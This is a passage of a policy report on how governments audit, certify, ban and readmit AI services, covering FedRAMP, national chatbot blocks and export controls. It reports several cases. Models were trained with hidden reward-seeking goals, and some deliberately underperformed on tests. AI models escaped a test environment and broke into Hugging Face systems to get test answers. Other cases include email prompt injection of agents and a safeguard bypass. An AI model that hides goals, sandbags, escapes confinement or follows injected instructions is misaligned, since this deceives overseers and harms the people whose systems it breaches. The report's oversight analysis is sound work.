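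Hirundo has an obvious interest in the result, so other laboratories should repeat the test before a government relies on it. Even if the gap is real, it may not be deliberate, since a model can pick up unintended associations from its training text. The origin of the gap matters less to an agency than the weaker code. Hirundo's work also suggests that a customer with the weights can repair a fault without the vendor, which no customer of a hosted service can do. But Hirundo verified the repair only on gaps it already knew about, so it would have missed any trigger that nobody thought to test.

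Blind audits come closer to what a state would face, because the investigators do not know what they are looking for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of doing whatever it believed the scoring system used in its training would reward, even when this did not serve the user. They gave four teams three days to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the goal. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, as a customer of a hosted service can, did not.

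Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access helps, and the fourth may have been unlucky. Still, it is plausible that more access helps, which matters for Chinese models in particular. An American agency can download DeepSeek's weights but not its training data, so it would have only part of what the successful teams had. The hidden goal also affected the model's answers to many ordinary questions, so the teams had many chances to notice something odd, whereas they would have almost none with a backdoor triggered by a single phrase.

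Automated auditors could make such searches cheaper. Later in 2025 another Anthropic team, led by Trenton Bricken, had AI agents audit the same model. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and the rate rose to 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many separate investigations. AI models have improved a great deal since then and are probably better auditors now.

The UK AI Security Institute had less success with a different kind of concealment. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues had one team prepare five models, some of which deliberately did worse than they could on certain tests. A second team, which could examine the models' internal workings, could not reliably tell which ones were holding back. A little extra training on the task brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models as well, so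 a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. For a supervisor, a low score on any test of dangerous abilities may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or only that it did not show it.

Microsoft researchers published a more direct method in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). A model tends to memorise some of the data used to plant a backdoor in it, so their scanner extracts memorised text and tests whether any of it acts as a trigger. The scanner needs the model's weights, so an outsider cannot use it on a hosted service, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same output. The team tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters, about a fiftieth as many as DeepSeek's R1.

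### The "black box" argument in court

In the litigation over Anthropic, the US government argued that an AI model is too large and opaque for officials to evaluate as they would a piece of hardware. The audits largely support this argument for hidden triggers. Engineers have no design to check a model against, as they do for a chip, and passing a test does not rule out behaviour that the testers never triggered.

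There are also strong replies to the argument that opacity should disqualify a model. Judge Lin was not persuaded by it, given the department's own testing of each new version of Claude. Rival models are just as opaque, so the same argument would mean the department could not safely use Claude's replacement either. The argument also overlooks that inspection involves several tasks, and that officials can establish a good deal about where data goes, who can change the model and how often it follows planted instructions.

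The argument is stronger when officials have a separate reason to suspect the vendor. Testing can lower the probability that a model contains something harmful, but it can't bring it to zero, so the remaining risk depends partly on how likely sabotage was to begin with. An official who thinks sabotage by an American company is very unlikely can reasonably accept test results that would not be enough for a company under Chinese law. The government's case against Anthropic therefore depended on whether the company's refusal of a contract term made sabotage more likely, which officials cannot determine by testing the model.

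### Assessors inside the company

An investigator who can see how a developer trains a model has a better chance of inspecting it well enough than one who gets only the finished model. In late 2026, two American developers started giving outsiders that kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a six-person team from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, was receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. It also works on more limited terms with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic had signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

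OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

METR's first report after the October announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust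 METR's judgement of it.

Redaction is a smaller problem for a state than for the public. The NCSC saw the Banbury inspectors' findings in full, and a mitigation agreement could likewise require an AI company's assessors to give their unredacted findings to officials with security clearance. Those officials would then have to protect commercial secrets that would be very valuable to the company's rivals.

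Both arrangements are voluntary, and the companies chose the assessors. Anthropic sensibly wants evaluators to have expertise and to hold no shares in the company they assess. But assessors cannot stop the release of a model, and no regulator sets the questions they must answer. For supervision, a state would want to choose or at least approve the assessors, as CFIUS does, and to specify in the agreement that they can see the training data and follow changes to each new version.

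With those additions, embedded assessors could have addressed the Pentagon's stated fear that Anthropic might "poison" a future Claude. People who watch a model being trained are more likely to notice sabotage than people who test the finished model. The department could reply that six outsiders cannot watch everything at a company that size, and that it would still depend on a supplier it no longer trusted.

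The same arrangement would help DeepSeek much less. Assessors at its offices would work under Chinese law, and American officials would have little reason to believe that the assessors had seen everything. American agencies would be left with the model's weights, which they can test in the United States.

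## FedRAMP: approval with required fixes

A federal agency that wants an AI model as a hosted service usually looks for one approved by the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), a small GSA office that vets cloud services for the whole government. Unlike CFIUS and Britain's Huawei inspectors, who had a reason to worry about a particular owner or manufacturer, FedRAMP requires ordinary vendors, such as Google or a start-up, to prove that their services are secure. After approval, a vendor must keep finding and fixing flaws for as long as it sells to agencies.

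The Obama administration created FedRAMP after its 2011 "Cloud First" policy pushed agencies to move their computing onto vendors' servers, according to ProPublica. Until then, each agency had vetted each service itself. A 2022 law directed agencies to accept existing approvals by default, but they may still ask for more, according to Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025).

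### One service, from application to monitoring

Suppose a company wants to sell a chatbot to agencies whose staff will paste sensitive but unclassified documents into it. The company first chooses an impact level, based on how much harm a leak or failure could do. In May 2026 the programme renamed the Low, Moderate and High levels Classes B, C and D, added an entry level called Class A, and began to call its approvals "certifications", according to its change log (FedRAMP, 2026). The chatbot would probably need Class C, the old Moderate and the most common choice.

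The level determines the control baseline, a list of required safeguards drawn from a NIST catalogue. The safeguards cover areas such as account access, staff training and incident response, and higher levels require more of them.

The company then hires an accredited outside firm to check its safeguards. On the route most vendors have used, an agency that wants the product reviews the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. FedRAMP does the final review, but the agency can start using the product before that review is finished, which caused trouble in the Microsoft case below.

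An approved service can still have known weaknesses. Under Rev5, the older version of the process, the company lists each weakness in a "plan of action and milestones" with a date for fixing it. It also scans its systems every month and sends in the results. Companies have usually had 30 days to fix a high-risk flaw, according to Litoborski (2026), *FedRAMP 20x Just Closed the Cadence Gap*.

FedRAMP is now replacing that routine. In June 2026 CISA ordered agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws first, and a notice from FedRAMP (2026) called the monthly scans "insufficient". The programme moved the date its new rules become compulsory from June 2027 to December 7, 2026. A company that misses that deadline can keep its certification until March 7, 2027 under a corrective action plan, and FedRAMP will tell every agency. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification.

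The plan of action largely disappears as a separate document. According to Knox Systems, which sells compliance services, the Class C list is the old Moderate baseline without the control that required the plan. Instead, the vendor reports its flaws continuously, and agencies are supposed to keep their own plans for flaws that require them to act.

### How long a company has to fix a flaw

For each flaw, a company has to judge whether an attacker is likely to be able to exploit it, whether malicious data from the internet can reach it, and how badly agencies would suffer, rated from N0 to N5. The deadlines below, from FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), apply to flaws that are both exploitable and reachable from the internet. Class A has the same deadlines as Class B.

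| Rating | Expected effect of an attack | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | Debilitating for more than one agency | 4 days | 2 days | 12 hours |
| N4 | Debilitating for one agency, or disruptive for several | 8 days | 4 days | 2 days |
| N3 | Disruptive for one agency | 32 days | 16 days | 8 days |
| N2 | Narrow effects | 96 days | 48 days | 24 days |

Deadlines are longer for flaws that are harder to attack. At Class C, the deadline is 16 days for an N5 flaw that probably can't be exploited and 192 days for an N2 flaw of that kind. By then, the company has to reduce the danger enough to lower the flaw's rating, but does not have to eliminate the flaw. FedRAMP calls this mitigation and reserves "remediation" for removing a flaw completely, a narrower meaning than this subject usually needs.

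Suppose the chatbot company holds a Class C certification and discovers a serious bug on March 10, 2027. Any user can upload a specially written document that can make the service reveal other agencies' conversations. Under FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), the company has five days to evaluate the bug. On March 15, the company rates the bug N5, exploitable and reachable from the internet. It then has until March 17 to bring the rating down, and in the meantime it should handle the bug as a reportable security incident.

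On March 16 the company's engineers block the malicious documents and isolate each agency's stored conversations. The worst an attacker could then do is disrupt one agency, so the rating falls to N3. Because the malicious documents no longer get through, the flaw also stops counting as internet-reachable. The company then has 32 days to make the next reduction. In April it rewrites the faulty code, which removes the flaw, and records the closure in its monthly report to agencies and FedRAMP.

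If the company does nothing, it must report the flaw as overdue and explain why. Agencies can then stop using the service. FedRAMP can require extra reports under a corrective action plan, mark the product "In Remediation" on its public marketplace, and finally revoke the certification. Under the rules, providers "must" report but only "should" meet the deadlines, so no fixed date triggers revocation. If the flaw still hasn't been dealt with after 192 days, on September 23, the company must list it as an "accepted vulnerability". Each agency then has to decide whether to accept it.

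The company also rates its own flaws and has an incentive to rate them low. FedRAMP warns that reckless or deliberate misrating will count against a certification, though it may discover the misrating only after an attack.

Some vendors have objected that they lack the staff to fix exploitable flaws within days. Pete Waterman, FedRAMP's director, answered that companies unable to do so should not sell to agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). Coalfire, which assesses vendors for the programme, reported that critics worry instead that companies will race to satisfy the reporting rules without becoming much safer.

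### Ten companies that did not answer their email

The clearest example of FedRAMP threatening revocation concerns unmaintained inboxes, not a security flaw. In 2025 an emergency warning about Cisco equipment failed to reach many cloud companies because nobody was maintaining the inboxes they had registered. FedRAMP made a working inbox a condition of certification from January 2026 and began testing it every quarter.

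The July test was the first in which a company could lose its certification for failing, and 652 services, or 99%, responded. FedRAMP (2026) publicly named the ten that had not, including products from Accenture, Forcepoint and CGI Federal. They had until August 4 to submit a plan, which they had to carry out by the end of that month. Any that missed the August 4 deadline would lose their certification the next day.

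FedRAMP's change log runs to mid-November and lists no revocations, though it mostly records new rules and website changes. Threatening a company over an unanswered email is much easier than doing so over a flaw in a product that agencies use every day.

### Faster approval, with AI at the front

Before the reforms, approval often took more than a year and sometimes nearly two. Just over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years, according to FedRAMP (2025). In March 2025 GSA announced a replacement called FedRAMP 20x. Companies on the old route, Rev5, describe their safeguards in long documents. Under 20x they mostly have to show with automated tests that the safeguards work, using measures called Key Security Indicators. At Class C, a company must check the state of its machines at least every three days, compared with once a month on Rev5.

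The first pilot drew 26 complete applications between May 30 and August 18, 2025, and the first approvals came in late July, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*. Staff finished reviewing only 13 of them during the pilot, partly because of unexpected demand and partly because of that autumn's government shutdown. Across both routes, the programme approved 144 services in fiscal 2025 and cleared its backlog, according to FedRAMP's timeline. FedRAMP announced in *Propelling Change* on June 25, 2026, that 20x was no longer a pilot.

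FedRAMP began prioritizing AI services on August 18, 2025. To qualify, a product had to be a conversational AI for routine use by federal workers. It needed demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers. It had to keep customers' data separate, and anything a model learned from that data could not leave the customer's environment without permission. The company had to be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. FedRAMP (2025) listed ChatGPT Enterprise as the first such product on September 2 and expected it to complete approval at the Low level by early November.

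By November 3, 2026, ChatGPT held a pilot certification at Class C and Google's Gemini for Government held one at Class B, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026). Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, had just become the first company to earn Class C under the complete 2026 rules. Nearly 100 products had started the process, including at least one from Anthropic. This does not conflict with the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, since FedRAMP reviews the security of a service, not whether its vendor should limit how the military uses it.

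The pilot certifications, which OpenAI and Google hold, are conditional. In July FedRAMP told holders to show progress towards the full rules at quarterly meetings or lose both the certification and their place on the marketplace.

### What FedRAMP does not test

None of the published criteria for AI priority concerns how a model behaves. A secure service can still run an unsafe model.

The model inside an approved service can also change. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached agencies on August 4, 2026, through ChatGPT Enterprise, which was already approved. Weeks earlier, one of those models had been involved in carrying out an autonomous digital attack. This was apparently the incident SC Media described, in which AI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's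 systems to get the answers to a test. Waterman concluded that companies must detect and counter attacks at machine speed, which concerns the defences of the services under attack more than the conduct of the model.

The 2026 rules also relax control over updates. Companies used to request approval for significant changes, but they now notify the government based on the type of change, according to a summary published by FedRAMP. This is sensible for a cloud service that changes every week, but the programme therefore gives little help to officials who worry about what a vendor's next model will do.

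Hijacking is a partial exception. FedRAMP defines vulnerabilities broadly, and its rules for internet-reachable flaws cover malicious data that travels indirectly into a system. An email that tricks an AI agent into sending out agency files seems to fit that description. If so, the vendor would have to rate the weakness and reduce the danger by filtering what the agent reads or restricting what it can do. Since no model yet resists every such attack, the weakness would probably go on the list of accepted vulnerabilities. But the vendor would still report it to agencies every month, in terms they could compare between vendors.

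FedRAMP reviews do not generally cover who owns a vendor either. The exclusion laws do, which is why DHS's order against DeepSeek covers lists of approved products. FedRAMP reviews can also miss where a vendor's staff are located. ProPublica found that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain its Government Community Cloud, which FedRAMP had approved at the Moderate level and which parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments used. Microsoft said it had told Justice officials about foreign engineers before 2020, but acknowledged that its written security plan for a more secure version of the product did not mention them. It has since stopped using China-based engineers on government systems.

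### Microsoft's government cloud

That more secure version, GCC High, is the best-documented case of reviewers approving a product they doubted. It includes email, Teams and other Office services, and agencies use it for information whose loss could have "severe or catastrophic" effects. ProPublica reconstructed the review from internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and from interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

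The Justice Department approved GCC High for its own use in early 2020 and soon installed it across the department. When the application reached FedRAMP that April, reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moves between servers and where it is encrypted. They said Amazon and Google routinely supplied such diagrams. Microsoft said the request was too difficult, so the reviewers asked to start with the email service alone, but they never got the detail they wanted for that either.

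Coalfire and Kratos, two assessment firms that Microsoft had hired, privately told FedRAMP that they could not get a full picture of the product, according to a former reviewer. FedRAMP had encouraged such warnings because it knew assessors might hesitate to criticise a paying client in an official report.

In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, the programme's interim director ended the process and told Microsoft it would have to start again. That December, Justice officials sided with Microsoft at a meeting. Waterman became director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review with a new team. The team was able to examine only two of the many services, found problems with how quickly Microsoft fixed flaws, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

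FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024. The team wrote in its summary that refusal would affect several agencies already using the product, and that approval with continued oversight was the "better value". In an attached report, FedRAMP warned agencies of unknown risks. Defence contractors were also using the product by then, and some feared that a refusal would put them in breach of their own contracts.

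Microsoft disputes much of this account. It says it supplied comprehensive documentation, that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, and that nobody gave it the 2024 team's verdict. John Bergin, Microsoft's liaison with the programme, argued that because FedRAMP accredits the assessors, it should have taken its complaints to them instead of redoing their work. Microsoft also says it has met the conditions of the approval. Kratos "absolutely refutes" that it would approve a product it could not fully check, and Justice's former chief information officer stands by her department's evaluation.

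Bergin's argument has some force, since a company can reasonably ask for a written standard before it spends months on drawings. It does less to explain five years of delay, because FedRAMP gave Microsoft a template and, by the reviewers' account, other cloud companies managed. ProPublica's evidence shows that the reviewers approved GCC High without knowing whether it was secure, though ProPublica did not report that anyone had broken into it through a flaw they missed.

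### Who checks the vendor's claims?

GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough", but to give agencies enough information to judge the risk themselves. A 2024 White House memo had described FedRAMP as an expert programme able to analyse and validate vendors' claims. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who co-wrote the memo, thinks the public expects the stricter role described in the memo.

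GSA's position would be reasonable if agencies had the staff to make these judgments. Around 2020, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that some agencies' reviews were poor and that FedRAMP had approved many of the applications despite missing details. In June 2026, the GAO made 12 recommendations on cloud security. It found that the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration had not fully carried out continuous monitoring and incident response for their cloud services (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices*).

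FedRAMP has about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, after cuts by the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency. Former staff told ProPublica it had become little more than a rubber stamp. GSA replied that it had strengthened governance and oversight since 2020. FedRAMP's move to automated evidence is a serious response to the staff shortage, because software can check hundreds of services every few days, whereas CFIUS officials made 40 site visits in 2025. But the vendor's own systems produce that evidence, so someone still has to verify that it is genuine.

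Assessors paid by the vendor do most of that task. GSA says this creates no inherent conflict for professional auditors. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee accused of hiding a cloud product's deficiencies from assessors and telling colleagues to do the same during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which prosecutors did not charge, says it reported the matter itself.

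There is less public evidence on what approval costs vendors than on how long it takes, and FedRAMP consulted in early 2026 on reporting assessment costs. There is also little evidence yet on whether 20x makes services more secure. The number and speed of approvals measure the programme's output rather than security, and FedRAMP acknowledged in November that it lacked the data to show how widely agencies use the pilot products.

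Agencies are meanwhile adopting AI on terms that make a later refusal harder. In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (2026), Dudley, a ProPublica reporter who has covered Microsoft's government business, compares today's cheap AI offers with the "free" security upgrades that technology companies gave agencies after the cyberattacks of the early 2020s, which she argues were not really free. An agency that builds its daily work around a chatbot on a pilot certification may be asking FedRAMP in March 2027 to approve a product it can no longer easily give up, as the Justice Department was with GCC High in 2023.

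## Bans that end when the fault is fixed

FedRAMP lets a cloud service in and then requires its vendor to keep fixing it. Several governments have done the reverse with AI services, banning a service until its company fixed a stated fault. The ban protects users immediately and gives the company a reason to act quickly, since it loses business until it does.

A ban that ends when the fault is fixed needs stated steps by which the vendor can regain access. In a workable process, the state describes the fault in writing so the company knows what to fix, names a test of whether the fix works, says who will judge the result, and sets deadlines for both the company and the judge. Without a deadline for the judge, a temporary ban can become permanent through neglect. American exclusion orders under FASCSA need not include any of this except, in a limited way, the reasons for the exclusion.

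### Five national blocks

Governments have temporarily banned three chatbots since 2023: OpenAI's ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI offers on the social network X.

| Block | Dates | Main faults named | Company's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT | March 30 to April 28, 2023 | No proper privacy notice, legal basis for training or age check | Carried out most of nine required measures | Access restored |
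| Italy, DeepSeek | From January 30, 2025 | Inadequate privacy policy, data kept in China, no EU representative | Withdrew its app and denied that EU law applied | "Definitive" order |
| South Korea, DeepSeek | February 15 to April 28, 2025 | Users' data sent abroad without consent | Appointed a representative and changed its data practices | Downloads resumed |
| Indonesia, Grok | January 10 to February 1, 2026 | Sexualised images of real people without their consent | Restricted image editing and wrote to the ministry | Access restored on conditions |
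| Malaysia, Grok | January 11 to 23, 2026 | The same | Added safeguards | Access restored |

The ChatGPT case began with a bug on March 20, 2023 that showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and part of subscribers' payment card details. Ten days later the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order against OpenAI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. On April 11 the authority offered to suspend the order if OpenAI carried out nine measures, all listed in the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

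Seven of the nine conditions were due by April 30. OpenAI had to explain how it trained its models on personal data and let people object, whether or not they used ChatGPT. It had to offer a way to correct false statements about a person, or delete the data if correction was impossible. It also had to choose a different legal basis for training on users' data and ask users their age. For the other two conditions, it had to run an information campaign by May 15 and submit a plan by May 31 for proper age checks, which had to be in operation by the end of September. Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) announced the conditions and warned that the investigation would continue even if the service came back.

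OpenAI reported on April 28 that it had carried out the first seven measures, and the block ended that day. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reports the authority's explanation, which relied on a letter from the company describing its changes. Some of the fixes were weaker than the demands. The Garante had asked for an age gate that excluded anyone who gave an age under 18, but OpenAI admitted 13- to 17-year-olds who confirmed that a parent had agreed. OpenAI said it was still researching how to correct false statements, and offered a form and an email address. The process had a written statement of the fault, a judge and a deadline, but the authority published no test of the fixes.

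OpenAI did less well on the measures due after ChatGPT returned. The order required it to agree an information campaign with the Garante first, but on May 15 it placed notices in two newspapers and pointed to an interview with its chief technology officer without doing so. The authority objected and later judged a revised plan unlikely to reach enough people. OpenAI replied that it had been given little more than a month, had few staff with experience of such work and might have misread the order. It chose an outside company, Yoti, to check ages, and told the authority a day before the September deadline. A regulator has much less leverage once it lifts a block, so it is better to require vendors to meet the hardest conditions before readmission.

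In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly over the campaign and partly over the company's conduct before the block. It found that the problem of inaccurate answers was "far from resolved" (translated) and passed it to the Irish regulator. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in one EU country answers mainly to that country's authority for its cross-border services, and Ireland had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024.

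The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's trial court, annulled the fine under that rule in March 2026. It held that the Garante should have sent the whole case to Ireland because it had not reached a final decision when the subsidiary gained recognition. The Garante had argued that it remained responsible for breaches completed before then. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the privacy rules. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) called the annulled decision the only final one of its kind in Europe. The four-week block had produced privacy notices, opt-outs and an age question, but the fine, which followed twenty months of investigation, produced nothing that survived in court.

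### Why DeepSeek complied in Seoul but not in Rome

According to Garante's *IA* (2025), the Garante asked DeepSeek on January 28, 2025 what data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to. It had removed its app from Italian stores, and it said the GDPR did not apply to it. When officials checked on January 30, the app was gone but the website was still accessible, according to Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). The Garante issued its order the same day.

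*The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, by the lawyer D'Ottavio, describes the order against DeepSeek as definitive, whereas the one against ChatGPT had been provisional. Romano lists its grounds as the privacy policy, the storage of data in China and the lack of a representative in the EU. DeepSeek could have fixed the policy and appointed a representative in a few weeks. The ChatGPT order also had no list of measures at first, and the Garante wrote one after OpenAI offered to cooperate. DeepSeek denied that the Garante had any power over it, so there was little to negotiate.

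South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission imposed a narrower ban. It suspended new downloads of the DeepSeek app but did not restrict existing users or the website. DeepSeek admitted that it had neglected parts of Korean privacy law and appointed a local representative. The commission then found that the company had sent users' data to firms in China and the United States without consent, including the text of prompts, which went to a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts on April 10 and published a new privacy policy for Korean users. Downloads resumed on April 28.

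Cost is the most likely reason for the difference. The Korean faults concerned consent, disclosure and one transfer, all of which DeepSeek could fix without moving its servers. Italy also objected to the servers being in China. If DeepSeek had accepted that the GDPR applied in Italy, it would have had difficulty denying that the law applied in the other EU countries, and disobeying a regulator's order can bring a fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. DeepSeek also had a working service to protect in South Korea, while it had already given up its app in Italy.

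The Korean fix was correspondingly narrow. The commission did not make DeepSeek move its servers out of China, so the exposure to Chinese law that worries security officials remained when the company returned. A privacy regulator can reasonably readmit a service that a defence ministry still bans from its own computers, because they are judging different faults.

### Whether Grok's fix held

In early January 2026, people were using Grok to undress strangers in photographs, and some of the images showed children. Malaysia's communications regulator sent X notices before blocking the chatbot, but thought the replies inadequate because they relied mostly on users reporting abusive images after they were made. X then limited Grok's ability to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Indonesia, which had also blocked Grok, lifted its block after X sent a letter listing its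 measures, and warned that it would restore the block if it found new violations.

Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested Grok later that month. It still often produced sexualised pictures of their colleagues, even when told that the person had not agreed. Users in Jakarta or Kuala Lumpur may have got different results, since X applied some limits only where local law required them. But the tests show why a letter is poor evidence that a model has changed. A regulator could have run the same prompts in an afternoon and repeated them every month after Grok came back.

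### Two Anthropic models, withdrawn and returned

In June 2026 the United States applied export controls, which restrict the supply of technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals, to two models from the American developer Anthropic. On June 9 the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The two share one underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop supplying both to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

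Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned in a letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic itself had warned about Mythos's hacking abilities. Officials had also seen a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, as quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

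Anthropic obeyed the order but thought it was disproportionate. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had described the bypass only verbally. It argued that no developer can stop every such bypass, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry. It later found that every model it tested, including weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

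A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable before its release, which is hard to reconcile with the official's account to Axios. CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports two other explanations: that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, and that the order continued the administration's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude.

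After two weeks of talks, the Commerce Department let the organisations listed in an annex to a June 26 letter, and their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks". The department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

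Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and reported no change to the underlying model. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and Fable passes the blocked requests to an older model. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests from ordinary programmers than before. According to Anthropic, government testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

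Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic's own list of commitments includes giving the government earlier access to major new models before release and providing computing power for government research. Lutnick kept the right to impose the controls again if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments.

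The new classifier only partly addresses the government's stated reason for the ban. It blocks a way of misusing Fable, but it can't detect whether a user works for a foreign intelligence service. The list of approved organisations for Mythos and the duty to report malicious activity address that danger more directly. The ban got a quick response from a vendor that can update its filters in days, but a written demand with a short deadline might have produced the same classifier without cutting off every user.

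The June order did not come with a complete process for getting it lifted. The government had not given Anthropic a detailed written description of the fault, a published test or a decision date, and the department that issued the order also decided whether the fault was fixed. The order was still lifted in under three weeks because Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily, which a smaller developer might not manage. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. By mid-October the government had still not published its framework for reviewing models, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, so other developers could not know what would trigger a similar order. The Pentagon's separate exclusion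 of Anthropic remained in place.

### Companies that prove they have reformed

Public purchasing law has a more settled way for companies to regain eligibility. Under the EU's 2014 procurement directive, a company that faces exclusion for corruption, grave misconduct or certain other faults can present evidence that it is reliable again, a process lawyers call self-cleaning. The company must show that it has paid or promised compensation for the damage, cooperated fully with investigators to establish the facts, and changed its technology, organisation or staff to prevent a repeat. If the purchasing authority accepts the evidence, it cannot exclude the company on that ground; otherwise it must give reasons for rejecting the evidence.

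When no court has set the length of an exclusion, the directive also limits it to five years from a conviction for the gravest offences and three years from the event for most other grounds. However, each purchasing authority judges a company's reforms for itself, so one ministry can accept them while another rejects them.

Britain's Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, keeps this approach but uses a different test. An authority considers whether the circumstances behind the exclusion are continuing or likely to recur. It can weigh the steps the supplier has taken, the time that has passed, and any promise to let officials verify its conduct, which resembles a small mitigation agreement. Ministers can also put a supplier on a central debarment list so that each authority does not have to repeat the inquiry, and the supplier can apply to be removed.

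The World Bank goes further and usually requires companies to reform before they can return. Its standard sanction for fraud or corruption in projects it finances is debarment with conditional release. The company is excluded for a minimum period, normally three years, and then until it meets the Bank's conditions, which usually include a working programme to prevent misconduct. The Bank's integrity compliance officer decides whether the company has met them, and the company can appeal to the Sanctions Board. In 2013 the Bank debarred a subsidiary of the Canadian engineering group SNC-Lavalin for ten years, with possible release after eight if it complied, and released it in 2021.

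Under both designs, the company has to prove that it has fixed the fault and pay for the evidence. The World Bank's version works better against a vendor that delays, because the ban does not expire on its own. It would suit an AI company that had hidden a security breach or misled an inspector. A faulty model would need a different test, such as a maximum failure rate on prompts that the regulator keeps secret, since a company can have a good compliance department while its chatbot still produces abusive images.

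### Correction before withdrawal

Under the EU's AI Act, a company normally gets a chance to fix its AI system before a state bans it. If a national authority finds that a system presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules, it tells the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The authority sets a deadline of up to 15 working days. If the company does not do enough in that time, the authority restricts or bans the system in its country and tells the European Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified throughout the EU. The period for objections is 30 days for banned practices, such as manipulating people in ways that cause serious harm.

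This procedure has nearly everything that the American order in June lacked. The authority must explain what is wrong, the deadline is short, and the Commission can overrule a national ban if another country objects. But an authority can demand withdrawal at the start if correction would not be enough.

The Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models directly. It can ask them to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict or withdraw their models. It can first open a dialogue with the developer and make the developer's promises binding.

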